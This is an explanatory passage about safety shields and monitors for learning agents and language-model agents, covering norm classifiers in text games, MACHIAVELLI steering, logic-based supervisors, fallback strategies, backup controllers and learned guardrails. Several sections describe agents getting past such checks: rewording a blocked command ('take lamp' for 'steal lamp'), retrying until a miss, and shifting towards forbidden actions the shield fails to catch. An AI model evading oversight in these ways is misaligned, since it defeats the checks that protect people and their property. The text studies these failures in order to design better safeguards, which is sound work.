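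The games often reward bad behaviour. In solutions written by expert players, 17.2 percent of the rewarded actions were marked as immoral. A shield for these games therefore has to block some actions that earn reward, as in Road Runner.

The agent used a language model to propose commands for the current scene and a learned value function, Q, to estimate the future reward from each. It then picked a command at random, with probability proportional to e^Q.

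The researchers built the norm classifier by training RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, on short everyday scenarios from *Aligning AI with Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks et al., 2021). The classifier took one sentence, made up of "I" and the command, and scored how immoral it sounded. The researchers used the annotations in the games only to measure the results.

### A penalty large enough to be a block

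The score changes the agent's choice through a simple rule. With θ for the threshold and c for a constant,

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − c if score(a) > θ

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) otherwise

Hendrycks and colleagues set c to 10 and θ to 0.39. In this example with invented numbers, the player is standing in a stranger's kitchen and the language model has proposed four commands. The last three columns give the chance that the agent picks each command.

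| Command | Q | Score | No shield | c = 1 | c = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| steal lamp | 5 | 0.8 | 64% | 41% | under 0.01% |
| open window | 4 | 0.1 | 24% | 41% | 73% |
| go north | 3 | 0.05 | 9% | 15% | 27% |
| kick dog | 2 | 0.9 | 3% | 2% | under 0.01% |

With a constant of 1, the agent still steals the lamp in two cases out of five. With a constant of 10, it almost never does, and it usually takes the best remaining command. A large enough constant therefore works as a block that falls back to the next-best action. To be large enough, the constant c has to be well above the gap between the values of the best flagged command and the best unflagged one.

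The rule has no effect if the classifier flags every command on the list. Every command loses 10, so their order stays the same and the agent does what it would have done without a shield. In that situation, the Road Runner Blocker instead chose the action it scored as least dangerous.

The agent made less progress and did more harm without the threshold, when the penalty was ten times the raw score. Every harmless command with a score of 0.2 then lost two points.

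### What perfect labels changed

Hendrycks and colleagues measured harm by adding up the severity of all the bad acts towards others in an episode of at most 100 actions. They measured progress as the percentage of the remaining points that the agent collected. They also ran the agent with perfect labels, using the game's own annotations instead of the classifier. In two further runs, the label reduced the agent's reward by 0.5 instead of blocking the action.

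| Agent | Harm per episode | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Classifier, deduction from reward | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Classifier, block | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Perfect labels, deduction from reward | 1.26 | 3.64% |
| Perfect labels, block | 0.13 | 3.52% |
| Human expert | 14.12 | 100% |

The classifier cut harm by 39 percent with almost no loss of progress. The paper's text gives the cut as 64 percent, but its tables do not support that figure. Deducting reward worked less well than blocking actions, even with perfect labels. Saunders and colleagues had found the same in Atari games.

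Most of the harm that remained with the shield came from the classifier's errors. Harm was 1.90 with the classifier and 0.13 with perfect labels, so the errors accounted for 1.77, or 93 percent of what remained. The other 0.13 arose where the agent had no harmless command on its list. Lookahead might have kept the agent out of some of those situations, so judging one action at a time added at most 0.13, about 4 percent of the harm done without a shield.

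I would not generalize that 4 percent to other settings. These agents collected less than 4 percent of the points, so they saw little of each game. The experts who finished the games did far more harm, partly because the games require it. An agent that got further would presumably face more situations with no harmless way forward, where a shield without lookahead would do worse.

The 1.77 also combines the classifier's own errors with errors caused by its limited input. RoBERTa received the command but not the scene, so neither it nor a better classifier with the same input could distinguish taking the player's own lamp from taking a stranger's. On commands along the experts' routes, a randomly chosen immoral command scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 72.5 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. The researchers set the threshold so that the classifier flagged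 10 percent of the harmless commands on those routes.

### Changing the list of proposals

The follow-up study by Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues (2022), *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives*, gave the norm model more information and moved it to an earlier stage. Their norm model was Delphi, which has 11 billion parameters and learned from 1.7 million human judgements of everyday situations. It received the last two scene descriptions along with the command. Running a model of that size at every step would have been too slow, so they used it once, while training the small language model that proposes commands. Each training example counted in proportion to

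1 − probability that Delphi calls the command bad

The small model therefore rarely learned to propose harmful commands. This resembles a pre-shield, but it is soft because nothing blocks the harmful commands that the model still proposes.

On a measure that ignored severity, the new agent's harm was 1.26 per episode, compared with 1.48 for the 2021 shield and 2.35 for the agent without a shield. The new agent also made slightly more progress than the 2021 shield, at 3.76 percent against 3.39. The paper reports 25 percent less harm than the 2021 shield, but that figure is for harm per unit of progress. Harm itself was 15 percent lower. Using perfect labels with the new method reduced harm to 0.45, so the norm model was still responsible for most of the remaining harm.

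In a side experiment, Ammanabrolu and colleagues kept the 2021 classifier as the shield but trained the model that proposes commands on additional game transcripts, so that it suggested more useful ones. Progress rose from 3.39 to 3.62 percent, and harm rose from 1.48 to 2.16. Either the agent proposed more forbidden actions or it proposed ones that the classifier missed more often, and we can't tell which from the totals.

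### Choosing from a menu

MACHIAVELLI, a 2023 benchmark by Pan and co-workers, replaces typed commands with multiple choice. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes it as 134 games with more than 572,000 scenes. The scenes are labeled for thirteen kinds of ethical violation, including deception, stealing and killing, and also for power-seeking and harm to other characters' wellbeing. Each choice leads to one fixed next scene, so that scene's labels serve as the labels of the choice (*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, 2025).

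Mujtaba and colleagues trained agents on ten of the games to collect points, then steered the finished agents with one classifier for each kind of violation. They mixed two sets of probabilities, one from the agent and one from the classifier:

π(a) = (1 − α) × P_agent(a) + α × P_classifier(a)

When α is 1, the classifier alone makes the choice. The steered agents were compared with an agent from the original benchmark that had trained with a penalty on flagged choices, much like the 2021 rule. In the table, an agent that chooses at random has a violation score of 100. Each run steered an agent away from one kind of violation, so the steered agents' figures for all violations are averages over those runs.

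| Agent | Points | All violations | Killing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12% | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for points only | 30% | 162 | 162 |
| Trained with the penalty | 28% | 106 | 102 |
| Steered afterwards, α = 0.5 | 16% | 100 | 101 |
| Steered afterwards, α = 1 | 12% | 95 | 50 |
| Perfect labels | 13% | 82 | 30 |

Mujtaba and colleagues stress that their method needs no retraining and can target one norm at a time. This is useful, but at α = 0.5 the steered agent lost nearly half its points, while the agent trained with the penalty kept 93 percent of them and committed about as many violations. The penalised agent probably had time to learn other ways of scoring, whereas steering turned the already trained agent away from the only ones it knew.

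The results for killing differ from those in the Infocom games. Killing was still at 30 with perfect labels, compared with 50 with the classifier, so classifier error explains less than half of the killing that remained. Some of the 30 may come from menus where every choice kills someone, and some from earlier choices that led to those menus.

On average, the classifiers missed about 10 percent of violations and were right in 89 percent of cases. Nearly 100 examples involved killing and almost 20,000 did not, so most of the choices that a classifier of average quality flagged as killing would be harmless. False alarms do less harm to steering than to a threshold, because steering only compares the choices offered together.

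Language models can also serve as the judge without special training on the games. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) tested a model called Jev as a detector of bad choices in MACHIAVELLI. Jev did best when it rated how bad each option was on its own. It scored 92 percent for harm and 84 percent for power on the measure on which the 2021 classifier scored 72.5 percent, but the comparison is loose because the games differ. It scored nearly seven points lower on games held out from the main test. Jev ranked choices but did not block any, so the test does not show how an agent would play with Jev as its shield.

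### Norms written as logic

Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2021), in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, took the opposite approach and wrote the norms down. They used a deontic logic, which is a logic of obligations. If O means "it is obligatory that", then

forbidden(p) = O(¬p)

permitted(p) = ¬O(¬p)

The agent played Pac-Man, in which the player eats pellets in a maze while avoiding ghosts. After Pac-Man eats a power pellet, the ghosts become "scared" and he can eat them for extra points. The "vegan" norm forbids eating ghosts. But the game has no "eat ghost" action, only moves and a stop, so the norm base also needs rules that define when an action counts as eating a ghost. For example, moving north counts as eating a ghost if the ghost is scared and is at most one cell from the square to the north.

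The logic is defeasible, so a rule that usually holds can give way to one the designer has ranked as stronger. It can express prohibitions, duties, permissions that act as exceptions, and abstract norms. In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022), Pac-Man has a duty to be benevolent, and further rules specify that eating a person is not benevolent. Another version of the supervisor, in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023), also forbids Pac-Man to stop where a ghost could move into it, which covers harm caused by standing still.

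The supervisor works as a pre-shield. Before each move, a theorem prover derives which actions the norms forbid, and the trained agent picks the best remaining action. If the norms forbid everything, the supervisor scores each action by the number of norms it complies with minus the number it violates, and allows those with the highest score. This treats all norms as equally important. If one action breaks a rule against killing and another breaks a rule against trespassing, they can tie, and the agent then picks the one it expects to earn more points.

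Neufeld and colleagues sketch a proof that the list of compliant actions is either empty or contains only actions that break no norm in the norm base. This guarantee covers only the current move. The proof does not ensure that the next list will contain any actions, because there is no model of how the ghosts will behave and no safe region.

Over 100 games, an agent that had learned to hunt scared ghosts ate an average of 1.7 per game. With the vegan norm, which forbids eating ghosts, it ate none. Its average score fell from 1,504 to 1,212, as expected since each ghost is worth 200 points, but its win rate rose from 87 to 92 percent. When the norm protected only the blue ghost, Pac-Man still ate it about once in 100 games. According to the supervisor's log, this happened either when the ghost had cornered Pac-Man or when Pac-Man reached a power pellet and the ghost in the same move. In the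 second case, the ghost was not yet scared at the time of the check, so the rule did not apply.

By studying violations, the researchers found four dangerous spots in the maze and added a norm against entering them when a ghost is near. In the next 100 games Pac-Man ate no blue ghosts. A verified shield would have computed those spots from a model. But the researchers could read the log, see which rule had failed and write a new one, which nobody can do with RoBERTa. The approach is weakest at linking facts to norms. Coordinates determine whether a move in Pac-Man counts as eating a ghost, but whether picking up a lamp counts as stealing depends on who owns it, which a floor plan doesn't show.

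### Context and wording

A norm classifier can misjudge an action when it lacks context. "I wait" sounds harmless, but not if someone is drowning beside the speaker, and a classifier that receives only the command cannot tell the difference. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024) uses a similar case, in which a moral judge reports that an idle agent had a duty to rescue a drowning person, along with the reason for the duty, and a shield generator uses that report. Delphi received the scene as well as the command, but the annotations that measured its success ignore context by design, so a judge that correctly excused a break-in would have been marked wrong.

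Wording can also change the verdict. Suppose the language model in the stranger's kitchen also proposes "take lamp", which has the same effect as "steal lamp". Its value is 4.9, and the classifier scores it 0.2 because the verb is milder. The shield blocks "steal lamp", and the agent now chooses "take lamp" 64 percent of the time, as often as it stole the lamp with no shield. The next-best action is often a rewording of the forbidden one, because commands with the same effect have similar values. Newer models may have this problem too. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, reports that their moral verdicts vary with the wording of the prompt and are more rigid and absolute than people's.

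### Whose judgement counts as a miss

Whether an action breaks a norm depends on who labels it, whereas in the water tank an action is either dangerous or not. Two of the annotators for the Infocom games independently labelled 42 situations with the same guide and agreed on the broad category every time. Ammanabrolu and colleagues then showed each of 210 annotated situations to five crowd workers. The workers agreed with the annotators on good or bad 67 percent of the time, and on the full label, with target and severity, 24 percent of the time. Pairs of workers agreed with each other on good or bad in 83 percent of cases, but the paper's reliability coefficient of 0.30 implies that workers who answered at random in the same proportions would have agreed about 76 percent of the time.

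Suppose the annotators label 100 actions forbidden, the crowd objects to only 67 of them, and a shield blocks 60. By the annotators' labels, the shield's miss rate is 40 percent. If all 60 blocked actions are among the crowd's 67, the shield misses 7 of the 67, or about 10 percent. If the 60 instead include all 33 actions the crowd finds acceptable, the shield blocks only 27 of the 67 and misses about 60 percent. A norm classifier's miss rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whose labels were used.

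Developers often keep disagreement among human judges out of training. Mujtaba and colleagues discarded training examples without a consensus among crowd workers. *Acting for the Right Reasons* proposes starting with automatic feedback from a hand-written theory, because human judges may be inconsistent. Both choices are sensible for a first experiment, but they leave out the cases where a household most needs help, such as the neighbour's drill. Labels can also reflect the norms of a narrow group, and Ammanabrolu and colleagues acknowledge that their data lean heavily towards Western norms.

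*Just Ask Jev* gives an example of a questionable label. The options were to find a quiet place for a nap or to get into an event by pretending to be a rich person on the guest list. The benchmark labels the nap as worse, while Jev assigned a 97 percent probability to the pretence being worse. Most readers would probably agree with Jev, but the benchmark counts its answer as an error.

Norms can also conflict. For example, the household robot might be forbidden to enter a guest's bedroom when a guest falls in there and calls for help. If the labels mark every breach separately, as in the Infocom games, both entering and staying outside are violations. If the labels mark an overall verdict after weighing everything, entering is fine. If 100 proposals break some rule and 10 of them are rescues like this one, a shield that stops the other 90 and allows the rescues has a miss rate of 10 percent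 by the first kind of label and zero by the second. A shield that stops all 100 has a miss rate of zero by both, even though it blocks the rescues.

MACHIAVELLI contains many conflicts between norms. Mujtaba and colleagues found that agents steered away from killing tended to deceive and spy more, probably because the menus offered a lie as the milder alternative. The killing classifier's miss rate does not count those lies. Someone has to decide how many lies one killing outweighs. With the logic of Neufeld and colleagues, the designer must at least state which rule takes priority.

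The choice of weights can change which classifier is better. Hendrycks and colleagues tried a second norm model, which rated how pleasant a situation is for the people in it. It allowed more harm overall than the first (2.44 against 1.90) but less of the most serious kind (0.040 against 0.054). The two would tie if the most serious acts counted about 40 times as much as they do now, which would make one killing count as much as 60 thefts. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that someone might weigh acts like murder 100 times as heavily as acts like theft, which would make the second model the better shield.

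## What happens after an action is blocked

When the shield blocked "steal lamp" in the stranger's kitchen, the agent typed "take lamp" instead. The block was correct, but the agent still took the lamp because the shield's fallback let it use its next-best command. Every shield has a fallback, whether or not its designer chose one, because the environment continues after a block.

Suppose the shield blocks the household robot from putting the visitor's charger into the charity box. Designers commonly use eight fallbacks after a block, and many systems combine several.

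| Fallback | What the robot does next |
|---|---|
| Remove blocked actions and renormalise | Picks at random among the remaining actions, in the same proportions as before |
| Next action on the ranked list | Packs its second choice, the owner's old scarf |
| Nearest permitted action | Puts the charger down beside the box |
| Fixed action | Stands still, holding the charger |
| Backup controller | Lets a simpler program put the charger back where it lay |
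| Try again | Proposes something new, which the shield checks |
| Ask a person | Asks the owner whose charger it is |
| Stop | Ends the tidying job |

### What makes a fallback safe

The post-shield that Alshiekh and colleagues built for the water tank replaces an unsafe action with an arbitrary permitted one, which the algorithm fixes beforehand for each state. The designer doesn't have to consider which one, because every permitted action keeps the agent in the safe region. The substitute still has to depend on the state. Leaving the valve alone is safe at 50 litres, but at 1 litre with the valve closed, the shield must block it because the tank could run dry.

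This works only if some action is permitted in every state the agent can reach. Logicians distinguish two properties of a set of rules:

satisfiable: for some course of events, some action obeys the rules

realizable: for every possible course of events, some action obeys the rules

The household robot might have two rules: stay at least a metre from every person, and never block a corridor for more than a minute. It can easily obey both in an empty house, but if two people stop to talk in the corridor, one on each side of the robot, it may be unable to. The rules are satisfiable but not realizable, because the robot can't control where people stand.

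In *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2025) call a shield "proper" if it can offer a safe alternative in every state. They tested the idea on a simulated robot that had to cross an unknown space and sensed obstacles with laser distance readings. A version without those readings crashed in 78 percent of its runs and reached its target in 22 percent. A shield with rules against collisions prevented every crash, but the robot reached its target in only 40 percent of runs. In many of the others, it swung back and forth in front of an obstacle until time ran out.

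The researchers therefore added a rule against loops, which forbids the robot to repeat an action in a place where it recently took the same action. This raised the success rate to 47 percent. The rule can also leave the robot with no permitted actions, especially if the shield remembers many steps and treats broad ranges of actions as the same. With a memory of 100 steps and the coarsest division of actions, the robot ran out of permitted actions in 336 of 500 trial episodes. With the finest division, this never happened in the trials, but a formal check showed that it could. Going 500 episodes without such a failure is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 0.6 percent per episode.

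The check takes place before the robot is switched on and requires a model of how the robot moves. Kim and colleagues list the time needed to compute a replacement action as an open problem.

Nothing in a classifier's training ensures that at least one action scores below the threshold. Suppose the robot has four harmless actions and a false-block rate of 30 percent. If the errors are independent, the shield blocks all four in 0.8 percent of cases. If the scores rise and fall together, because something about the room raises all of them, it could block all four in up to 30 percent. When every action was blocked, the Road Runner Blocker and Srinivasan and colleagues' critic allowed the one with the lowest score, even though the threshold classed it as dangerous. Lowering the threshold makes such cases more common, until the robot's actions depend almost entirely on the classifier rather than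 the task.

### Using the agent's other options

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) sorts verified methods by how they change the agent's action. Masking removes blocked actions before the agent chooses, replacement substitutes another action, and projection changes the action to the nearest permitted one.

Masking usually goes with renormalising. An agent that chooses at random has a probability π(a) for each action. The shield sets the blocked ones to zero and scales up the rest until they add up to 1:

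new π(a) = π(a) / (sum of π over the permitted actions), if a is permitted

new π(a) = 0, otherwise

Suppose the robot next to the stairwell would go east with probability 0.6, go west with 0.2, go north with 0.1, and wait with 0.1. A shield that tolerates no risk permits only going west and waiting, whose probabilities sum to 0.3. Dividing each by 0.3 gives a probability of 0.67 for going west and 0.33 for waiting. If the robot had been certain to go east, the sum would be zero and the division would be undefined. In that case, Heck and colleagues have the robot choose among the safe actions with equal probability.

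When a learned shield blocks an action and renormalises the remaining probabilities, any forbidden action it missed becomes more likely. Suppose a robot that must not pack a visitor's belongings would pack her handbag with probability 0.5, her charger with 0.3 and the owner's old scarf with 0.2. If the classifier catches the handbag but misses the charger, the charger's probability rises from 0.3 to 0.6. A learned pre-shield must also classify every action in the list, including those the agent would never have proposed. If 20 of the actions are forbidden and the classifier misses each with an independent probability of 1 percent, there is about an 18 percent chance that at least one stays on the list.

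A ranked list has a similar weakness, because the same classifier judges every substitute and can err each time. Suppose the robot ranks the handbag first, then the charger, the neighbour's drill and the scarf. Only the scarf is allowed, and the classifier independently misses each forbidden item with a probability of 10 percent. The robot then has a 27 percent chance (1 − 0.9³) of packing something it shouldn't, compared with 10 percent if it stood still after the first block.

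Projection suits actions that are quantities, such as speeds:

nearest(s, a) = the permitted action with the smallest distance from a

One way to define the permitted actions is a control barrier function, a quantity that reaches zero at the edge of the safe region. The rule limits how fast an action may let it shrink. If the quantity is the robot's distance from the stairwell, and the robot can change speed at once, a simple version is

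speed towards the stairwell ≤ k × distance

With k equal to 1 per second, a robot 0.6 metres away may approach at up to 0.6 metres per second. If the agent proposes 1.0, projection reduces the speed to 0.6, which keeps as much of the agent's plan as the rule allows. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, choosing the permitted turn closest to the agent's proposal raised the success rate of the robot without laser readings from 47 to 69 percent.

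Projection replaces a blocked action with the nearest one the shield permits, which puts the agent on the edge of the permitted range, where a learned shield's errors are. Suppose a robot's true speed limit is 0.6 but the classifier has learned 0.65. Whenever the robot tries to move at 1.0, projection will set its speed to 0.65, which is too fast. A random speed between 0 and 0.65 would be too fast in only 8 percent of cases. Fisac and co-workers, cited by Krasowski and colleagues, argue that in uncertain real environments the action that leads farthest from danger performs better than the nearest safe one.

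Projection replaces a blocked action with the nearest permitted one, but for many actions nobody knows how to define a suitable distance. If the distance between two e-mails is the number of words that differ, the nearest permitted e-mail is a light rewording of the blocked one and may have the same effect.

Krasowski and colleagues compared replacement, projection and masking on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum upright and holding a drone steady against disturbances. All three methods used the same precomputed safe region. They trained five learning algorithms ten times each. Unshielded agents broke the safety limits during training, even after their performance levelled off, while shielded agents never did. In the drone task, replacing blocked actions with a random permitted one earned more reward on average than projection or masking, and the shield intervened less often.

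This result is useful but narrow. The researchers had to invent a form of masking for continuous actions, and it works only if the permitted actions form a box with the same centre as the full range. Masking may have done worse because this version removed many safe actions. Both tasks were also small enough for the safe region to be exact, so the comparison shows which fallback is best for learning when every substitute action is safe. It doesn't measure how well each fallback works when a classifier mistakes unsafe actions for safe ones.

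### When doing nothing does harm

The most common fixed action is to do nothing, perhaps because it seems harmless, but it can often make matters worse. A car that stops in the fast lane, or a drone that switches off its motors, is in more danger than before. A household robot that freezes in a doorway during a fire blocks the way out, and one that freezes while pouring hot oil from a pan into a jar will spill it.

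This kind of harm may not violate a formal specification. Krasowski and colleagues note that designers often settle for "legal" or "passive" safety, which does not count unavoidable collisions caused by others against the agent. A robot that stands still in a dark corridor may therefore count as safe even if people keep tripping over it.

Stopping halfway is a particular problem for office assistants, because many of their tasks have steps that only make sense together. Suppose an assistant is moving a meeting, and after it cancels the old booking, the shield blocks the new invitation because the guest list contains an outside address. The shield may have judged each action reasonably, but the meeting is no longer scheduled. If the assistant moves a folder by deleting the original and then writing the copy, a block between the two steps destroys the folder.

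A designer can prevent some of these failures by having the shield check the whole sequence before the assistant takes a step it cannot undo, and by putting the risky steps last. For example, an assistant moving a folder should copy it before deleting the original, so that a block between the two steps leaves only a spare copy. This helps less when later steps depend on how other people respond, because the shield can't check, for instance, an e-mail reply that hasn't arrived yet.

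### Handing over to a backup controller

A backup controller is a second program that takes over when the first one is about to cause harm. The classic verified version is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in 2001. A complicated controller normally runs the system and needs no proof. A simple backup is proven to bring the system to safety from any state in a certain region, and a small piece of decision logic switches to it before the system can leave that region.

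For the household robot, the simple controller might be "brake as hard as possible". Let v be its top speed, b the rate at which it can slow down, and T the time between two checks. The logic must hand over when

distance to the stairwell ≤ v × T + v² / (2b)

The handover distance has to equal the distance the robot may cover before the next check plus its braking distance. At 1 metre per second, with checks every 0.2 seconds and braking of 1 metre per second squared, that is 0.7 metres. If a heavy load halves the braking rate, it is 1.2 metres.

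The backup can also be a plan instead of a controller. Krasowski and colleagues describe a method in which, before each action, a program searches for a short sequence of actions that ends in a region where the system can stay safe indefinitely. It executes only the first action and then searches again. If it finds no new sequence, it carries out the rest of the old one. As long as the model is right, the robot therefore always has a complete escape plan. (If disturbances can push the robot off course, the search has to allow for the worst of them.)

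With a learned shield, the warning can come too late even when the classifier's verdict and the choice of fallback are both correct. Suppose a classifier recognises the danger only when a robot is 0.4 metres from a stairwell. The robot needs 0.5 metres to stop, so even if its brakes work perfectly, it goes over the edge at about 0.45 metres per second.

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, learned both the warning and the backup from data. Their system has a task policy, which pursues only reward, and a recovery policy, which tries only to get away from danger. A safety critic scores the risk of the task policy's proposal:

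execute the task policy's action if its risk ≤ ε

execute the recovery policy's action otherwise

Before the agent started its task, the researchers trained the critic and the recovery policy on recorded violations that they had caused deliberately, for example by steering the agent into the nearest obstacle. The critic then kept learning from the combined behavior of the task and recovery policies, so its estimates reflected how good the recovery policy was at getting the agent out of danger.

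The tests covered six simulated tasks, including mazes and lifting a block without toppling its neighbours, and one task in which a real surgical robot had to reach a target without touching obstacles. The researchers measured

(successes + 1) / (violations + 1)

over the whole of training. In simulation, Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times as high as the next-best method, and on the real robot 3 times as high. The other methods usually completed about as many tasks but with many more violations. The ratio does exaggerate small differences, since an agent with 100 successes scores 101 with no violations and 50.5 with one. There were also only three runs per method on the real robot. Still, the separate counts support the same conclusion for most of the simulated tasks.

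In the block-lifting task, the method performed well with 1,000 recorded steps instead of 20,000, but much worse with fewer than that. The type of recovery policy mattered more than the amount of data. One version used a learned model of the environment to plan a way back to safety, and another learned which action to take in each state. Both did well in the mazes, but only the planning version did well at lifting blocks. Thananjeyan and colleagues suspect that planning compensated for errors in the critic.

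In most of the tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when violations occurred. The critic had predicted the danger, but the recovery policy failed to prevent it. Thananjeyan and colleagues find this encouraging, because a system that recognises danger could call a human supervisor where recovery is hard to learn. That would help only if the supervisor had time to act. The result doesn't show whether the recovery policy chose badly or the critic detected the danger too late for any policy to help, and in the second case a person would have been too late as well.

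Most safety filters for language models have no recovery policy. They classify an output and, if it looks harmful, the system refuses to act. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) argue that refusing is not always safe and that classifiers trained on labelled examples fail on unfamiliar dangers. They used reinforcement learning, with safety as the goal, to train a guardrail that works on the AI system's internal representation of the situation. It monitors the agent's actions in real time and replaces risky ones with safe ones. Because it doesn't depend on the agent's inner workings, developers can put the same guardrail around different models.

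In tests on language-model agents in simulated driving and online commerce, the guardrail reportedly kept the agents from catastrophes such as collisions and bankruptcy reliably, without hurting their performance. Refusing actions can itself cause bankruptcy. Suppose an agent runs a small online shop and has over-ordered umbrellas. If the guardrail refuses every further transaction, the shop has rent to pay and no income, so preventing bankruptcy requires a way to sell the umbrellas.

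The two settings suit the method well because a simulator can detect a collision or an empty bank account, so developers can train the guardrail over thousands of simulated runs. Training a recovery policy for an agent that has offended a customer would be much harder, since someone would first have to build a simulator that predicts the effect of an apology.

### Trying again, asking and giving up

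An agent that writes text often just tries again after a block, and the classifier may miss any new forbidden attempt. If it misses 10 percent of forbidden attempts and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 27 percent over three attempts and 65 percent over ten. Keeping that chance at 10 percent over three attempts would require a miss rate of about 3.5 percent.

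Not every new attempt is forbidden, though. Let b be the miss rate and h the probability that an agent responds to a block with something harmless, and ignore false blocks. If the agent may retry as often as it likes, the chance that a forbidden action eventually gets through is

b / (1 − (1 − b)(1 − h))

Suppose a shield allows every harmless action and misses each harmful one with 10 percent probability. If an agent attempts a harmful action and keeps responding to blocks until something passes, the chance that a harmful action gets through is 11 percent if nine out of ten of its responses are harmless, 18 percent if half are, and 100 percent if none are. The risk of retrying therefore depends mostly on how the agent responds to a block. An agent that learns the reason for a block can look for another way to do the task, and some coding agents return a reason with each denial to allow this.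 The reason can also help an agent find a wording that passes.

Retries help when the shield has blocked a harmless action. If it blocks 10 percent of harmless actions and the errors are independent, only one harmless action in a thousand is blocked three times in a row. Retrying an identical proposal helps less, because the classifier will probably block it again. The agent has to change something, and if the original block was correct, a small change in wording may be enough to get the harmful action through.

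Asking a person brings in a judge who may know things the classifier doesn't. In the earlier example of 200 objects a day, the shield stopped about 3 of 4 forbidden actions and about 20 harmless ones, so the owner would get 23 questions a day. If she answers carefully, she can rescue nearly all of the harmless actions. But she can also approve a forbidden one:

total miss rate = b + (1 − b) × (chance that she approves a forbidden action)

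If the classifier misses 25 percent of forbidden actions and the owner wrongly approves one in ten of those it catches, 32.5 percent get through. If she is tired of the questions and approves half, 62.5 percent get through. Asking her therefore always lets through at least as many forbidden actions as a firm block, and it makes sense only because a firm block stops so many harmless ones.

Asking the owner also takes time. A robot that keeps moving at 1 metre per second covers 10 metres while its owner thinks for 10 seconds, so it has to wait somewhere safe. It also needs another fallback in case nobody answers, because the charger can stay beside the box until evening but the pan of oil can't be left that long.

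The last resort is to stop the whole task, which limits retries. The limit is a compromise, because false blocks add up over a long task. Suppose a harmless task has 100 steps, the shield has a 1 percent chance of wrongly blocking each one, and its errors are independent. Stopping at the first block would end about 63 percent of such tasks, and stopping at the third would end about 8 percent. But the higher limit also gives a misbehaving agent more chances. If an agent makes only forbidden attempts and the shield misses 10 percent of them, the chance that one gets through is 10 percent when the task stops at the first block and about 27 percent when it stops at the third.

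| Rule | Harmless tasks that end early | Forbidden agents that succeed at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first block | 63% | 10% |
| Stop at the third block | 8% | 27% |

Waiting until the third block to stop the agent saves most of the harmless tasks but nearly triples the number of forbidden attempts that succeed. Developers of coding agents also set such limits. Whatever the limit, the agent should stop where leaving the task unfinished does no damage, which may be several steps after the block.

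### Which action the agent learns from

If the agent is still learning, the designer must also decide how to record blocked actions. Suppose the robot proposes to roll east, the shield makes it wait, and it earns no reward. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four ways of recording this, shown here with an invented penalty of 1.

| What the learning algorithm credits | Robot's record |
|---|---|
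| The proposed action | East earned 0 |
| The proposed action, with a penalty | East earned −1 |
| The executed action | Waiting earned 0 |
| Both, with a penalty for the proposal | East earned −1, waiting earned 0 |

Crediting the executed action gives the most accurate record, and Alshiekh and colleagues did this. Some learning algorithms, however, assume that the recorded actions come from the agent's current policy, and a blocked action's substitute comes from the shield. In Krasowski and colleagues' drone task, crediting the agent's proposed action with a penalty led to the highest reward and the fewest interventions, whether the shield used replacement or projection. These agents also did better than the average unshielded agent. Crediting the executed action helped only with projection.

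Thananjeyan and colleagues also credited the outcome to the proposed action, and they did not penalize the agent for being overruled. When they credited the executed action instead, the agent rarely completed the block-lifting task. They explain that the task policy then never learns what its own proposals lead to, and may keep proposing the same unsafe actions.

Alshiekh and colleagues note that if an agent receives the substitute action's reward when its proposal is blocked, proposing unsafe actions can be part of the best policy. This does no harm behind a verified shield as long as the shield stays on. Behind a learned shield, each unsafe proposal is another chance for a miss, so a penalty for blocked proposals seems better. But the penalty applies only to the forbidden actions the shield catches. Suppose the shield stops a robot from putting handbags in a charity box but sometimes misses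 chargers. The robot is penalised for handbags but still earns the full reward for each charger that gets through, so it may shift to chargers even faster than it would without the penalty. Someone therefore has to find the misses and penalise them too, for example by checking the box before the van arrives.

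## Tests of systems that combine written rules with learned judgement

A shield for the household robot can keep the written rule about property and use a trained network only to judge who owns what, much as Tan and colleagues' robot did. Other designers have a language model write the rules, or use proofs to find where a trained network needs a shield. Each design keeps part of the verified shield's guarantee, under its own conditions.

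### Learned facts under a written rule

Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, wrote their shields in ProbLog, a logic programming language in which facts can be uncertain. In their example, a car's neural network gives an 80 percent probability that there is an obstacle ahead, and under one rule, accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash 90 percent of the time. From these probabilities, the program calculates that accelerating is safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28.

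The shield doesn't permit or block an action outright. It makes each action more or less likely, depending on how safe the action is compared with the agent's average:

new π(a) = π(a) × safe(a) / average safety

average safety = sum of π(a) × safe(a) over all actions

Suppose the robot would pack the visitor's handbag with probability 0.5, her charger with 0.3 and the owner's old scarf with 0.2. Its ownership network gives the handbag a 0.1 probability of being the owner's, the charger 0.5 and the scarf 0.9.

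| Item | Chance before | Probability that packing it is safe | Product | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handbag | 50% | 0.1 | 0.05 | 13% |
| Charger | 30% | 0.5 | 0.15 | 39% |
| Scarf | 20% | 0.9 | 0.18 | 47% |

The products add up to 0.38, the robot's chance of packing something harmless without the shield. The shield raises it to 0.64. Yang and colleagues prove that the reweighting never lowers this chance in any state, because the new value equals the average of safe(a)² divided by the average of safe(a), and an average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average.

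This guarantee depends on the estimates being right. If the network swaps its estimates for the handbag and the scarf, the formula steers the robot towards the handbag. The guarantee is also weak, because it means only that the shield won't make the robot less safe. A robot that would otherwise pack the handbag 98 percent of the time, and the other two items 1 percent each, still packs the handbag 88 percent of the time with this shield. The shield blocks an action completely only if its estimated safety is exactly zero.

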